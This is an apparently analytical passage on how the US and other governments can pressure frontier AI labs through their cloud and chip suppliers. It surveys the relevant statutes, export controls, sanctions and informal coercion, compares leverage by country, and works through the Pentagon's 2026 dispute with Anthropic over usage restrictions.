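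Two other features of compute make it easier to cut a lab off. Compute is excludable, meaning that its owner can deny it to a particular customer, whereas people can copy data and software and go on using the copies. Also, only a few firms make the chips and the equipment used to make them.

Cutting off a lab's computing takes away its capacity to serve customers and train new models, but not the models it has already built. A trained model is a set of files, so a lab that loses one provider can run the model elsewhere if it has a copy and can find suitable machines.

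Akimitsu measures how concentrated each part of the supply chain is on an index from 0 to 1. The cloud market scores about 0.14, high-bandwidth memory 0.42 and advanced chip packaging 0.81. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 1, because a single company makes them. By these figures alone, the cloud looks like the weakest chokepoint in the chain.

The cloud is still the best place to put pressure on one particular lab. A cloud company can suspend a single customer without affecting the others, whereas blocking chip-making machines would hurt every lab that needed the chips, and only after a delay. An individual lab can also be more dependent on its cloud provider than the market-wide score indicates.

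### Cloud companies as go-betweens for regulators

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues saw these properties as an opportunity for regulation. They propose that compute providers secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, keep records that help governments see who is doing what, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules against customers who break them.

They argue that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data. Providers already hold most of the relevant information, such as how many chips a customer uses and how those chips communicate. This information can help distinguish a large training run from everyday use of a finished model, and it can show roughly how much compute the work used. A regulator could then require a report on any training run above a set size.

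The same system could serve a government that wanted weaker safety rules. Records of large training runs would help officials find a lab that had skipped a required safety test, but also choose the best moment to threaten a lab that had refused a military contract. How officials used the records would depend largely on whether the law specified the permitted uses.

The *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) argues that a dominant state can also use its position to organise public goods that other countries would struggle to provide on their own, though it will tend to choose the version that suits it best. A common safety standard for powerful models might be one such good.

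The United States began adopting parts of the idea, then largely changed course. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs by foreigners. The department still had not made the rule final a year later, when President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI. A broader scheme, the Framework for the Diffusion of Advanced AI Technologies, sorted countries into three tiers for access to American AI technology. Clayton and colleagues treat it as an example of a threat not to sell. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, just before most of its requirements were due to apply.

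The June 2026 export restrictions applied to a single lab and placed no general reporting duty on cloud companies. Such an order is faster to issue than a general rule, but it gives labs less warning of what the government will object to.

### Does the theory fit a state and its own companies?

Farrell and Newman wrote about states that coerce foreigners, so their theory applies quite directly to a European lab that rents from an American cloud company. But Anthropic and most of its suppliers are American, so the US government would be acting on domestic firms, under the US Constitution.

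Clayton and colleagues point out that any government can influence domestic companies through taxes and regulation, but must use threats or rewards to influence foreign firms it does not control. Congress could pass a law forbidding a safety clause in military contracts. An official who threatens a lab's cloud supplier instead may do so because Congress has not passed such a law, or because a court might strike it down.

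Domestic targets also have better defences. They can sue under the constitution, lobby legislators and appeal to voters. Farrell and Newman explain that governments find it hard to create new coercive powers because people at home worry that officials will use the powers on them as well as on foreigners.

Farrell and Newman's internet case is the closest parallel to the AI cases, because the hubs were American companies. The US government collected huge amounts of data through these companies, but it mostly did not make them cut others off. Farrell and Newman say this was because the government lacked the legal institutions to force the companies to do so, and because several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. By 2019, Farrell and Newman had also noticed that cloud providers were becoming hubs.

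This precedent suggests that the US government would watch labs through their suppliers more readily than it would cut them off. In February 2026, however, Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors. The government was plainly willing to use the chokepoint, but its legal power to do so was much less clear, and legal power is the part of the theory that matters most in a domestic dispute.

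An American lab has fewer ways to escape American pressure than a foreign target does. Iran could look for banks outside American reach, but Anthropic would still be subject to American orders if it rented servers abroad, because it is an American company.

Drezner warns against calling every use of economic pressure "weaponized interdependence" because he thinks this inflates threats. His warning applies to the president's instruction that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models, because that instruction did not put pressure on Anthropic through any company it depends on.

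### Using a hub can drive people away

The main objection to relying on this kind of power is that it doesn't last. People who fear being cut off look for alternatives, and if enough of them leave, the hub is no longer central. Drezner cites China's decision to withhold rare-earth exports from Japan in 2010, which appeared to work at the time but weakened China's leverage in the long run.

Farrell and Newman already accepted much of this in their 2019 article. It describes how American action against ZTE pushed China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips, and how the renewed sanctions on Iran led European politicians to discuss their own payment system. They argue that users stay with a hub only while leaving would be worse for them than staying. They thought the greatest danger to American power would come from allies, who control important parts of these networks and could build replacements.

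In a later essay, *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, Farrell and Newman respond to other scholars who had tended to study such networks as sources of efficiency. They argue that denying access and collecting data in bulk had become important forms of power that existing theories explained badly. Their argument is a good reason to study chokepoints, but it does not establish how long chokepoints last.

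Clayton and colleagues model this objection. Each country protects itself by supporting its own alternatives and ignores the harm this does to others, so the world economy splits up more than is good for anyone. In the simplest version of the model, every country abandons the dominant state's system entirely. The dominant state can do better by binding itself to use less coercion, because other countries then have less reason to leave.

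How quickly this would happen in AI is uncertain. Drezner observes that technologies with very large fixed costs are generally harder to disrupt, and few industries have higher fixed costs than frontier AI. A lab that decided today to switch to suppliers outside American control would need years to do so. In the meantime, the US government could use the chokepoint several times and see little sign of the damage.

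Foreign customers can move out of the US government's reach sooner than the labs can. A European bank that uses Claude could switch to a model it runs on its own servers, perhaps a Chinese one with published weights, if it feared that the government might suddenly turn Claude off. Legal limits on the government's power over American labs may therefore serve the government's interests, because they give foreign customers a reason to keep buying.

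## List the powers the United States can use on suppliers

The US government has authority over nearly all of Anthropic's suppliers, but no statute clearly lets it order a cloud company to stop serving an American lab. Its powers are narrower, and Congress wrote most of them to address other problems. To assess any of these powers, an analyst needs to know whom it binds, what it requires a supplier to do, how quickly it works, what an official must find before using it, and who can review the decision.

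### Keeping a company out of Pentagon systems

The secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force can exclude a company from work on the Pentagon's most sensitive computer systems under 10 USC 3252 (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*). The statute covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it.

The secretary must consult procurement officials, then determine in writing that the step is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Until December 2024, the secretary also needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on an intelligence assessment. Congress removed that requirement, so a determined secretary can now act within days.

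The statute lets the Pentagon reject a bidder that fails its security standards, reject one that scores badly on supply-chain risk, or tell a contractor not to use a particular subcontractor. These powers apply only to purchases for national security systems. The statute gives the excluded company no right to advance notice or a hearing. If the Pentagon keeps its reasons secret, the statute also bars court review. However, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that this bar may block review only of the decision to keep the reasons secret.

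### Keeping a company out of other agencies

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the head of any federal agency exclude a company from that agency's technology purchases, including cloud services (41 USC 4713). Two of the agency's senior officials must first recommend the exclusion, and the company gets 30 days to object. In an urgent case the agency can exclude the company at once and hear its objections afterwards.

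This statute covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or manipulate a product, which makes it easier to use against an American lab. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld an exclusion of Claude in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), partly because the model's built-in restrictions might stop it doing what the military needed. CCIA, a technology trade association, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for adding to contractors' uncertainty. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the ruling may not be final.

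The Act also allows orders that cover many agencies at once, under 41 USC 1323 (*Functions and authorities*). An interagency council recommends an order, and the company again has 30 days to object. The secretary of homeland security then decides for civilian agencies, the defense secretary for the military and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. All three must act to exclude a company from the whole government. The officials can also order agencies to remove products already in use. When Endrias and Rozenshtein wrote in March 2026, they knew of only one public order. It was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and covered only intelligence contracts.

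A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion or an order in the D.C. Circuit. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review procedures*, only that court and the Supreme Court can hear the case. The judges may rely on classified evidence that the company never sees.

For Amazon, these statutes mainly affect the resale of Claude. Amazon might have to remove Claude from a cloud service it sold to an agency, but it could keep renting servers to Anthropic and selling Claude to everyone else. Anthropic's direct loss would be small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), writes that government use is a tiny portion of Anthropic's revenue. He expects the company to lose some further revenue from contractors that would rather drop Claude entirely than run separate systems for their government and private work.

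### Putting government orders first

The US government could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to take compute away from a lab by placing an order with the lab's supplier. Title I lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before other customers' orders. If the Pentagon placed one of these "rated orders" with SpaceX for 100,000 GPUs, SpaceX would have to fill it first, even if that meant taking machines from Anthropic.

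The president needs only to consider the order necessary or appropriate for national defence and find that the company can fill it. Commerce Department rules generally give the company 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order. SpaceX could refuse on certain grounds, such as being unable to deliver on time, but wilfully disobeying the order is a crime. The Act also protects a company that obeys from claims for damages, so Anthropic probably could not recover its losses from SpaceX. A court could review the order but would probably defer to the president on what national defence requires.

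The president cannot use the Act to seize a data centre. The original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

It is less clear whether the government could use the Act to obtain a model without its safety restrictions. Hegseth raised this possibility with Anthropic in February 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Commerce rules let a company reject a rated order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, and a lab could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that national defence comes first. Hegseth used a different power, so the courts did not have to decide this question.

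The Act also lets the government demand information from companies, which can help it monitor labs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this power to require reports from developers of the most powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters. The power remained in the Act after President Trump revoked that order.

Most of the Defense Production Act may lapse within days. Congress had extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A draft of the next stopgap funding law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the law in early September. A separate bill would add five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's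 *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

The Act last lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they could arguably still place rated orders under some existing contracts.

### Requiring an export licence

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive products or technology abroad, or shares technology with a foreigner inside the United States. The department usually publishes a rule that applies to everyone, but it can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for the exports it lists.

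Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes these letters as fairly common in the chip trade with China. Commerce can send one if it finds that the activity may involve weapons of mass destruction, or on other grounds in its regulations, such as certain military uses. Commerce does not publish the letters.

This can work quickly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the earlier rules, and it took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

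A letter to Nvidia or a cloud company could delay a lab's data centre abroad. It would not usually stop Amazon from renting servers in Virginia to Anthropic, because nothing would leave the country. A lab is more exposed through its foreign staff and customers. The June 2026 order, which was probably issued under this Act, restricted foreigners' access to finished models.

A company that receives a letter can apply for the licence. Congress exempted decisions under the Act from most ordinary court review. A judge could therefore consider a constitutional claim, or perhaps a claim that Commerce exceeded its powers, but probably not whether the decision was sensible.

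### Emergency powers and sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely or entirely from abroad. The Treasury Department can then sanction people or organisations. American companies must freeze the target's assets and stop providing services, usually at once, unless they have a licence. The target can ask the Treasury to lift the sanctions or sue in a federal court, where judges tend to defer to the government on foreign policy.

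The Act could devastate a foreign lab that rents computing from American companies. It is harder to use against an American lab, because the emergency must have a foreign source and the president can freeze only property in which a foreigner has an interest. In February 2026, the Supreme Court also held that the president could not use the Act to impose tariffs. Endrias and Rozenshtein think the ruling will make judges more sceptical of new uses for old security statutes.

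The best-known case involving a cloud company began in February 2025, when President Trump declared an emergency over the International Criminal Court. The court, a Microsoft customer, had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The government sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, but not the court itself.

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Khan lost access by both accounts, but Microsoft did not say in its statement whether the company or the court cut him off.

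The case alarmed European customers even though Microsoft continued to serve the court. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

A European lab could face the same problem if the United States sanctioned its chief executive. Its American cloud supplier would have to work out which of its services to the lab also counted as services to the chief executive. If sanctioned people owned half or more of the lab, the Treasury would treat the whole lab as sanctioned.

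### Writing the demand into a contract

The government is a large customer, and it can refuse to buy unless a supplier accepts its terms. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause would let the military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's policy forbids it.

The clause binds only companies that sign the contract, but it can still put pressure on a lab that has not signed. The District Court records that the military had been using Claude through partners' platforms, and that those partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A partner cannot promise the military every lawful use of a model if the lab that developed it forbids some of those uses. The partner has to persuade the lab to change its policy, offer another model or give up the contract.

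An agency can ask for such a clause without a national security finding. It can add the clause to its next contract or negotiate it into an existing one. Bidders can protest to the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims, but both usually let agencies decide what they need to buy.

A lab can also give up more than it expects if it accepts limits that depend on current law. Endrias and Rozenshtein raise the concern that if the restrictions in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement rest on existing law and Pentagon policy, the government could loosen them later without OpenAI's consent.

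### Asking without an order

Informal coercion, such as a private call from an official to a cloud company, requires no statute. The supplier has no legal duty to comply, but it may do so within hours.

Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks in 2010 is the classic example in cloud computing. On 28 November, WikiLeaks began publishing a collection of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. After attackers flooded its website with traffic, it moved to servers rented from Amazon. On 30 November, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon about WikiLeaks. Amazon stopped hosting the site the next day, and Lieberman called on other companies to do the same.

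Amazon denied that the government inquiry or the attacks had prompted its decision. It said WikiLeaks had broken the terms of service because it did not control the rights to the documents. Amazon also thought it implausible that WikiLeaks had redacted so many of them carefully enough to protect innocent people.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the call mattered. Even if Amazon believed every reason it gave, it might not have acted that day without the call. Cloud contracts usually contain broad rules on acceptable use, so a supplier under pressure can often find a clause to cite.

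WikiLeaks quickly moved its site to a host in Sweden, but a lab that needs hundreds of thousands of GPUs could not switch suppliers that way. The First Amendment limits government threats to suppliers, but a lab might have trouble using it in court, because it would have to learn of the call and show that a threat, rather than the supplier's own judgement, had caused the loss of service.

In March 2026, Mowshowitz considered this kind of pressure, often called jawboning, a danger to Anthropic. He doubted it would work, because most of the largest American companies used Anthropic's models and Amazon and Google had a lot to lose. The argument is weaker for a small lab with one supplier and no powerful investors.

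### The powers compared

| Power | Whom it binds | What the supplier must do | Speed | Finding needed | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 USC 3252 | Pentagon contractors on national security systems | Leave the excluded company out of that work | Days | Risk of sabotage by an adversary; no milder measure available | Federal courts, with a disputed bar if the reasons are secret |
| 41 USC 4713 | Contractors of the agency that acts | Leave the company out of covered work for that agency | After 30 days' notice, or at once if urgent | Risk of sabotage or manipulation by any person; no milder measure available | D.C. Circuit |
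| Orders under 41 USC 1323 | Agencies, and contractors in their work for them | Leave the company or product out of that work | More than 30 days | Supply-chain risk, on a council's recommendation | D.C. Circuit |
| Defense Production Act | Any company able to fill the order | Serve the government before other customers | Usually 10 or 15 working days to reply | Need for national defence | Federal courts |
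| Is-informed letter | The company that receives it | Stop the stated exports until it has a licence | At once | Risk of weapons development or certain other uses | Commerce Department; courts on narrow grounds |
| Sanctions | All American people and companies | Freeze assets and stop services to the target | Usually at once | National emergency with a foreign source | Treasury Department; federal courts |
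| Contract terms | Companies that sign | Keep to the terms | Next contract or amendment | None | Government Accountability Office; Court of Federal Claims |
| Informal coercion | Nobody | Nothing, legally | Hours or days | None | Federal courts, if the lab can prove a threat |

### A threat can be broader than the law behind it

Section 3252 covers only purchases for national security systems, so it gives the government much less power than Hegseth's threatened ban on commercial activity with Anthropic suggested.

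The government's lawyers soon described a much narrower ban to the California court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). They even accepted that a contractor with a general licence could use Claude to write software for a national security system. In August the court ruled that the wider boycott exceeded the statute.

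Congress can impose something closer to a boycott. Endrias and Rozenshtein point to a 2018 law that bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm, as a substantial part of any system. Even that law does not forbid contractors from selling to Huawei.

A broad threat can also make the action that follows look mild. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned against seeing the Pentagon's formal designation of Anthropic as a retreat. He thought the Pentagon was using section 3252 to its fullest extent, and that the designation seemed restrained only because Hegseth had threatened far more than he had the power to do.

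A threat deserves attention even if it has no legal basis. Duffy reports that several defence contractors began moving to other AI providers within days of Hegseth's announcement, before the Pentagon had named the statute it was using. An analyst should therefore record the threat and the statute separately. The statute shows what a supplier would have to do, while the threat is a better guide to what a nervous supplier might do before any court has ruled.

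## Check what other governments can do

An analyst can assess any other government with the same four questions, which cover replacement, jurisdiction, usable powers and knowledge of the lab. China scores well on all four, but mainly against Chinese labs. Most other governments score well on only one or two.

### China controls which chips its labs can import

A Chinese lab can buy Nvidia's better chips only if the United States allows the export and China allows the import. In December 2025 President Trump let Nvidia sell China the H200, which had been the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024. Chinese officials then delayed the imports for months. They feared that American chips would hold back China's own chip industry and create a cybersecurity risk, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

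In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each company had to state how many chips it needed and why. The total for all three might be less than 200,000, while a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. The Korean news report *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026) added that companies could use the H200s only to train models, and would have to run the finished models on Chinese chips. The applications also show officials what each lab is planning.

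Few of the chips reached mainland China. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). CNews, a Russian trade publication, reported in *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) that in November hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not let them in. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) had expected this. They saw the July decision as temporary relief for labs short of training chips, and thought the government still wanted China to supply itself.

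Local governments in China also finance computing centres that companies can use. This gives officials some leverage over small labs, but probably little over large ones. In June 2026 Shenzhen's government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Huawei chips had been used to post-train a large DeepSeek model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines an existing model and needs much less compute than building one. Losing access to a cluster of that size would matter little to a lab that wants 100,000 chips.

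### How official guidance affected DeepSeek

The clearest case of Chinese officials changing a lab's work came in 2025. Officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and the company delayed its next model after failing to train it on them, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The news site The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, adds that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei's engineers on site. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. It had planned to launch the model in May.

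Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek released an updated model, V3.1, that August in a format it said would suit the next generation of Chinese chips. The Chinese government had recently begun discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20. But DeepSeek had its own reason to prepare for Chinese chips, because the United States had suddenly restricted exports of the H20 that April. The delay is therefore better evidence of official influence than the new format.

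According to these reports, officials were trying to build up a Chinese chip industry, and no safety rule was at stake. The case still matters for safety policy because DeepSeek suffered a serious setback, losing months to competitors. Adding or dropping a rule about what users may do with a model would usually hurt a lab much less, so a government with this much influence could probably get a lab to do that too.

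DeepSeek could fall back on Nvidia in 2025, but doing so is now harder. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive has told investors that training on domestic chips is a major priority. In November 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* described plans to use Huawei's chips for the company's next major model.

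### American restrictions strengthen China's hold on its labs

Chinese labs had been getting around the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. The US Commerce Department restricted these rentals in November 2026. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, had estimated that they could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Nvidia also stopped shipping H200 chips to China.

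The effects appeared within weeks. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot AI warned its major releases might take more than a year instead of six months. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, which cannot meet the demand. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in December the founder of another lab, MiniMax, rated its new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power.

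The US government can seriously harm Chinese labs, but doing so also makes them more dependent on their own government. A lab that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad has to wait for Huawei's, and Chinese officials have far more influence over Huawei than over a data centre in Southeast Asia.

China may also restrict the release of models. In July 2026 officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which also covered limits on who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. Limits on releases would pressure the labs directly, and limits on investors would do so through their funding. The government might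 apply the rules only to future models, or never adopt them.

### What the Emirates control, and what Washington kept

A country that hosts data centres controls the land, electricity and permits they need, and can use that control most easily before construction starts. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of the electricity in 2024, the energy regulator requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match the power they request from the grid, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). In Chile, a court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre in 2024 because the assessment had not covered the effects of climate change on local groundwater, and Google withdrew the design.

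The Irish and Chilean authorities were concerned with electricity and water. An official could use the same permits to bargain over a lab's safety policy, but a company that has not yet built anything can look for another country.

The United Arab Emirates has more to bargain with than most hosts because it is also rich. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). It also has a framework with the United States for a 5 GW campus, which would equal Parekh's estimate of Anthropic's entire capacity in 2026. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI.

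Washington kept control of the chips, which need American export licences. In return for access, the Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on their cooperation with China. When the White House announced the partnership in May 2025, it said the Emirates would also finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those they built at home. Saudi Arabia has taken a similar approach with HUMAIN, its state-backed AI company, which plans 2,200 megawatts of data centres.

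Suppose an Emirati official wanted OpenAI to change a rule about political content. The official could delay electricity for the next part of the campus, and OpenAI would lose some of its planned growth. The threat would be stronger once OpenAI relied on machines already running there, because it could not move the buildings. Economists call this an obsolescing bargain, in which a foreign investor loses bargaining power once it has sunk money into a site. But AI chips age quickly, as Marciniak points out. If the US government stopped licensing replacements, the chips in the Emirates' expensive campus would soon be outdated.

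Recent events in Southeast Asia support this view. Governments there had authority over the data centres where Chinese labs rented Nvidia chips, but the US government decided that the labs should lose access. Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A host that wants more chips therefore has to consider Nvidia's rules as well as the US government's.

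### What Europe and Britain can demand

The European Union can regulate any lab that sells there. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. Withdrawing Claude would also affect Amazon and Google, which resell it to European customers.

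A lab that refuses an EU demand can lose its European sales and pay a fine, but it keeps its American data centres, whereas a US demand can put its whole business at risk. The participation constraint therefore limits what the EU can demand. If Europe provided a fifth of a lab's value, the lab would be better off leaving Europe than accepting a demand that cost it a quarter of that value. The lab might also comply by offering a special version in Europe and changing nothing elsewhere.

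The EU has little compute of its own to withhold. Its InvestAI programme is meant to help build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Even five would hold fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single SpaceX site with some 550,000. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Europe would still import the chips and that its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

Europe has one chokepoint. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government licenses their export. But export licensing is too slow and too broad to use against a single lab. The Netherlands has used it to keep the most advanced machines from China since 2019, largely because of American pressure.

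Britain's leverage is weaker because its market is smaller and its AI Security Institute has relied mostly on labs' cooperation to test their models. But Britain does have strong surveillance powers. In early 2025, according to press reports, the government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data in its cloud. Apple then withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. A similar order to a lab's cloud provider could give the government information about the lab, but Apple's response shows that a company can change what it offers in one country without changing its policy elsewhere.

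European and British competition cases on cloud services might lead to better terms for labs from their suppliers, but they would not give either government control over the supply of chips.

### Countries that only buy access

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. The figure comes from an index by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, which also found that the fifty top-ranked foundation models all came from those two countries. Nearly everyone outside those two countries reaches frontier models through companies and clouds that a foreign government can regulate.

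These countries are mostly targets of this kind of leverage because they control nothing a frontier lab would struggle to replace. They can stop buying, but few buy enough for that to matter. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, customers who used them through the big cloud platforms lost them too. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

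Woodward and Rogoyski expect the United States to restore access selectively, perhaps in return for limits on Chinese technology or purchases of American products. American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and would rather keep those customers, but the June order showed that their government can overrule them.

Building national data centres may only partly reduce a government's dependence on American suppliers. About 70% of the projects in the think tank's index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that stops using an American cloud may still depend on American chips. It could instead keep copies of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and enough machines to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, which many governments can afford.

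For most countries, the best protection is probably to run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no foreign government can switch it off. The model may be somewhat worse, however. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The best open models are also mostly Chinese, so a country that counts on getting the next one is exposed to any export limits China adopts.

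Buyers can eventually build alternatives together. Although Europe was allied with the United States, it built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because Washington could deny access to GPS in a crisis. That took many years and billions of euros, and an AI system would need replacing much more often than a satellite.

### The ranking

The United States has more leverage than any of these governments. The order below reflects power over a lab's sales as well as its compute. On compute alone, the Emirates would rank above the EU.

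1. China has the most leverage, but mainly over Chinese labs. It controls chip imports and has great influence over domestic suppliers, and DeepSeek delayed a model after following official guidance.
2. The EU can fine any lab that sells there or take its model off the European market. It does not need Washington's permission, but a lab can refuse by giving up its European sales.
3. The United Arab Emirates controls the site and power for a planned 5 GW campus and can invest heavily in labs. It depends on American chip licences and has already accepted American conditions to get them.
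4. Britain can demand data from cloud companies, as its reported order to Apple shows. It has less market power than the EU and no large supply of compute to withhold.
5. Countries that only buy access have the least leverage. In June 2026 they lost two models because of an American order and had no comparable power to get them back.

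## Worked case: the Pentagon's attempt to separate Anthropic from its suppliers

In February 2026 the Pentagon tried to stop every company that worked with the US military from doing business with Anthropic. No government had come closer to cutting a frontier lab off from its suppliers. The dispute began over the terms of a contract.

### The contract and the two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, partly through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

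Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered a similar clause for every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two. Ordinary bargaining with a customer had therefore loosened Anthropic's safety policy before anyone threatened its suppliers.

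Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei (2026) wrote that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would not have ruled this out. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it had not accepted.

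The Pentagon held that the military has its own standards for deciding how to use a tool it has bought. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that officials saw many grey areas in what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon, and thought it unworkable to argue over individual cases with a company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later told the District Court that Anthropic's executives had described a possible exception process in which the military would have to call the company in real time and ask. A commander would understandably find that unacceptable. Anthropic replied, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that to its knowledge the two restrictions had not affected a single government mission.

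### The deadline

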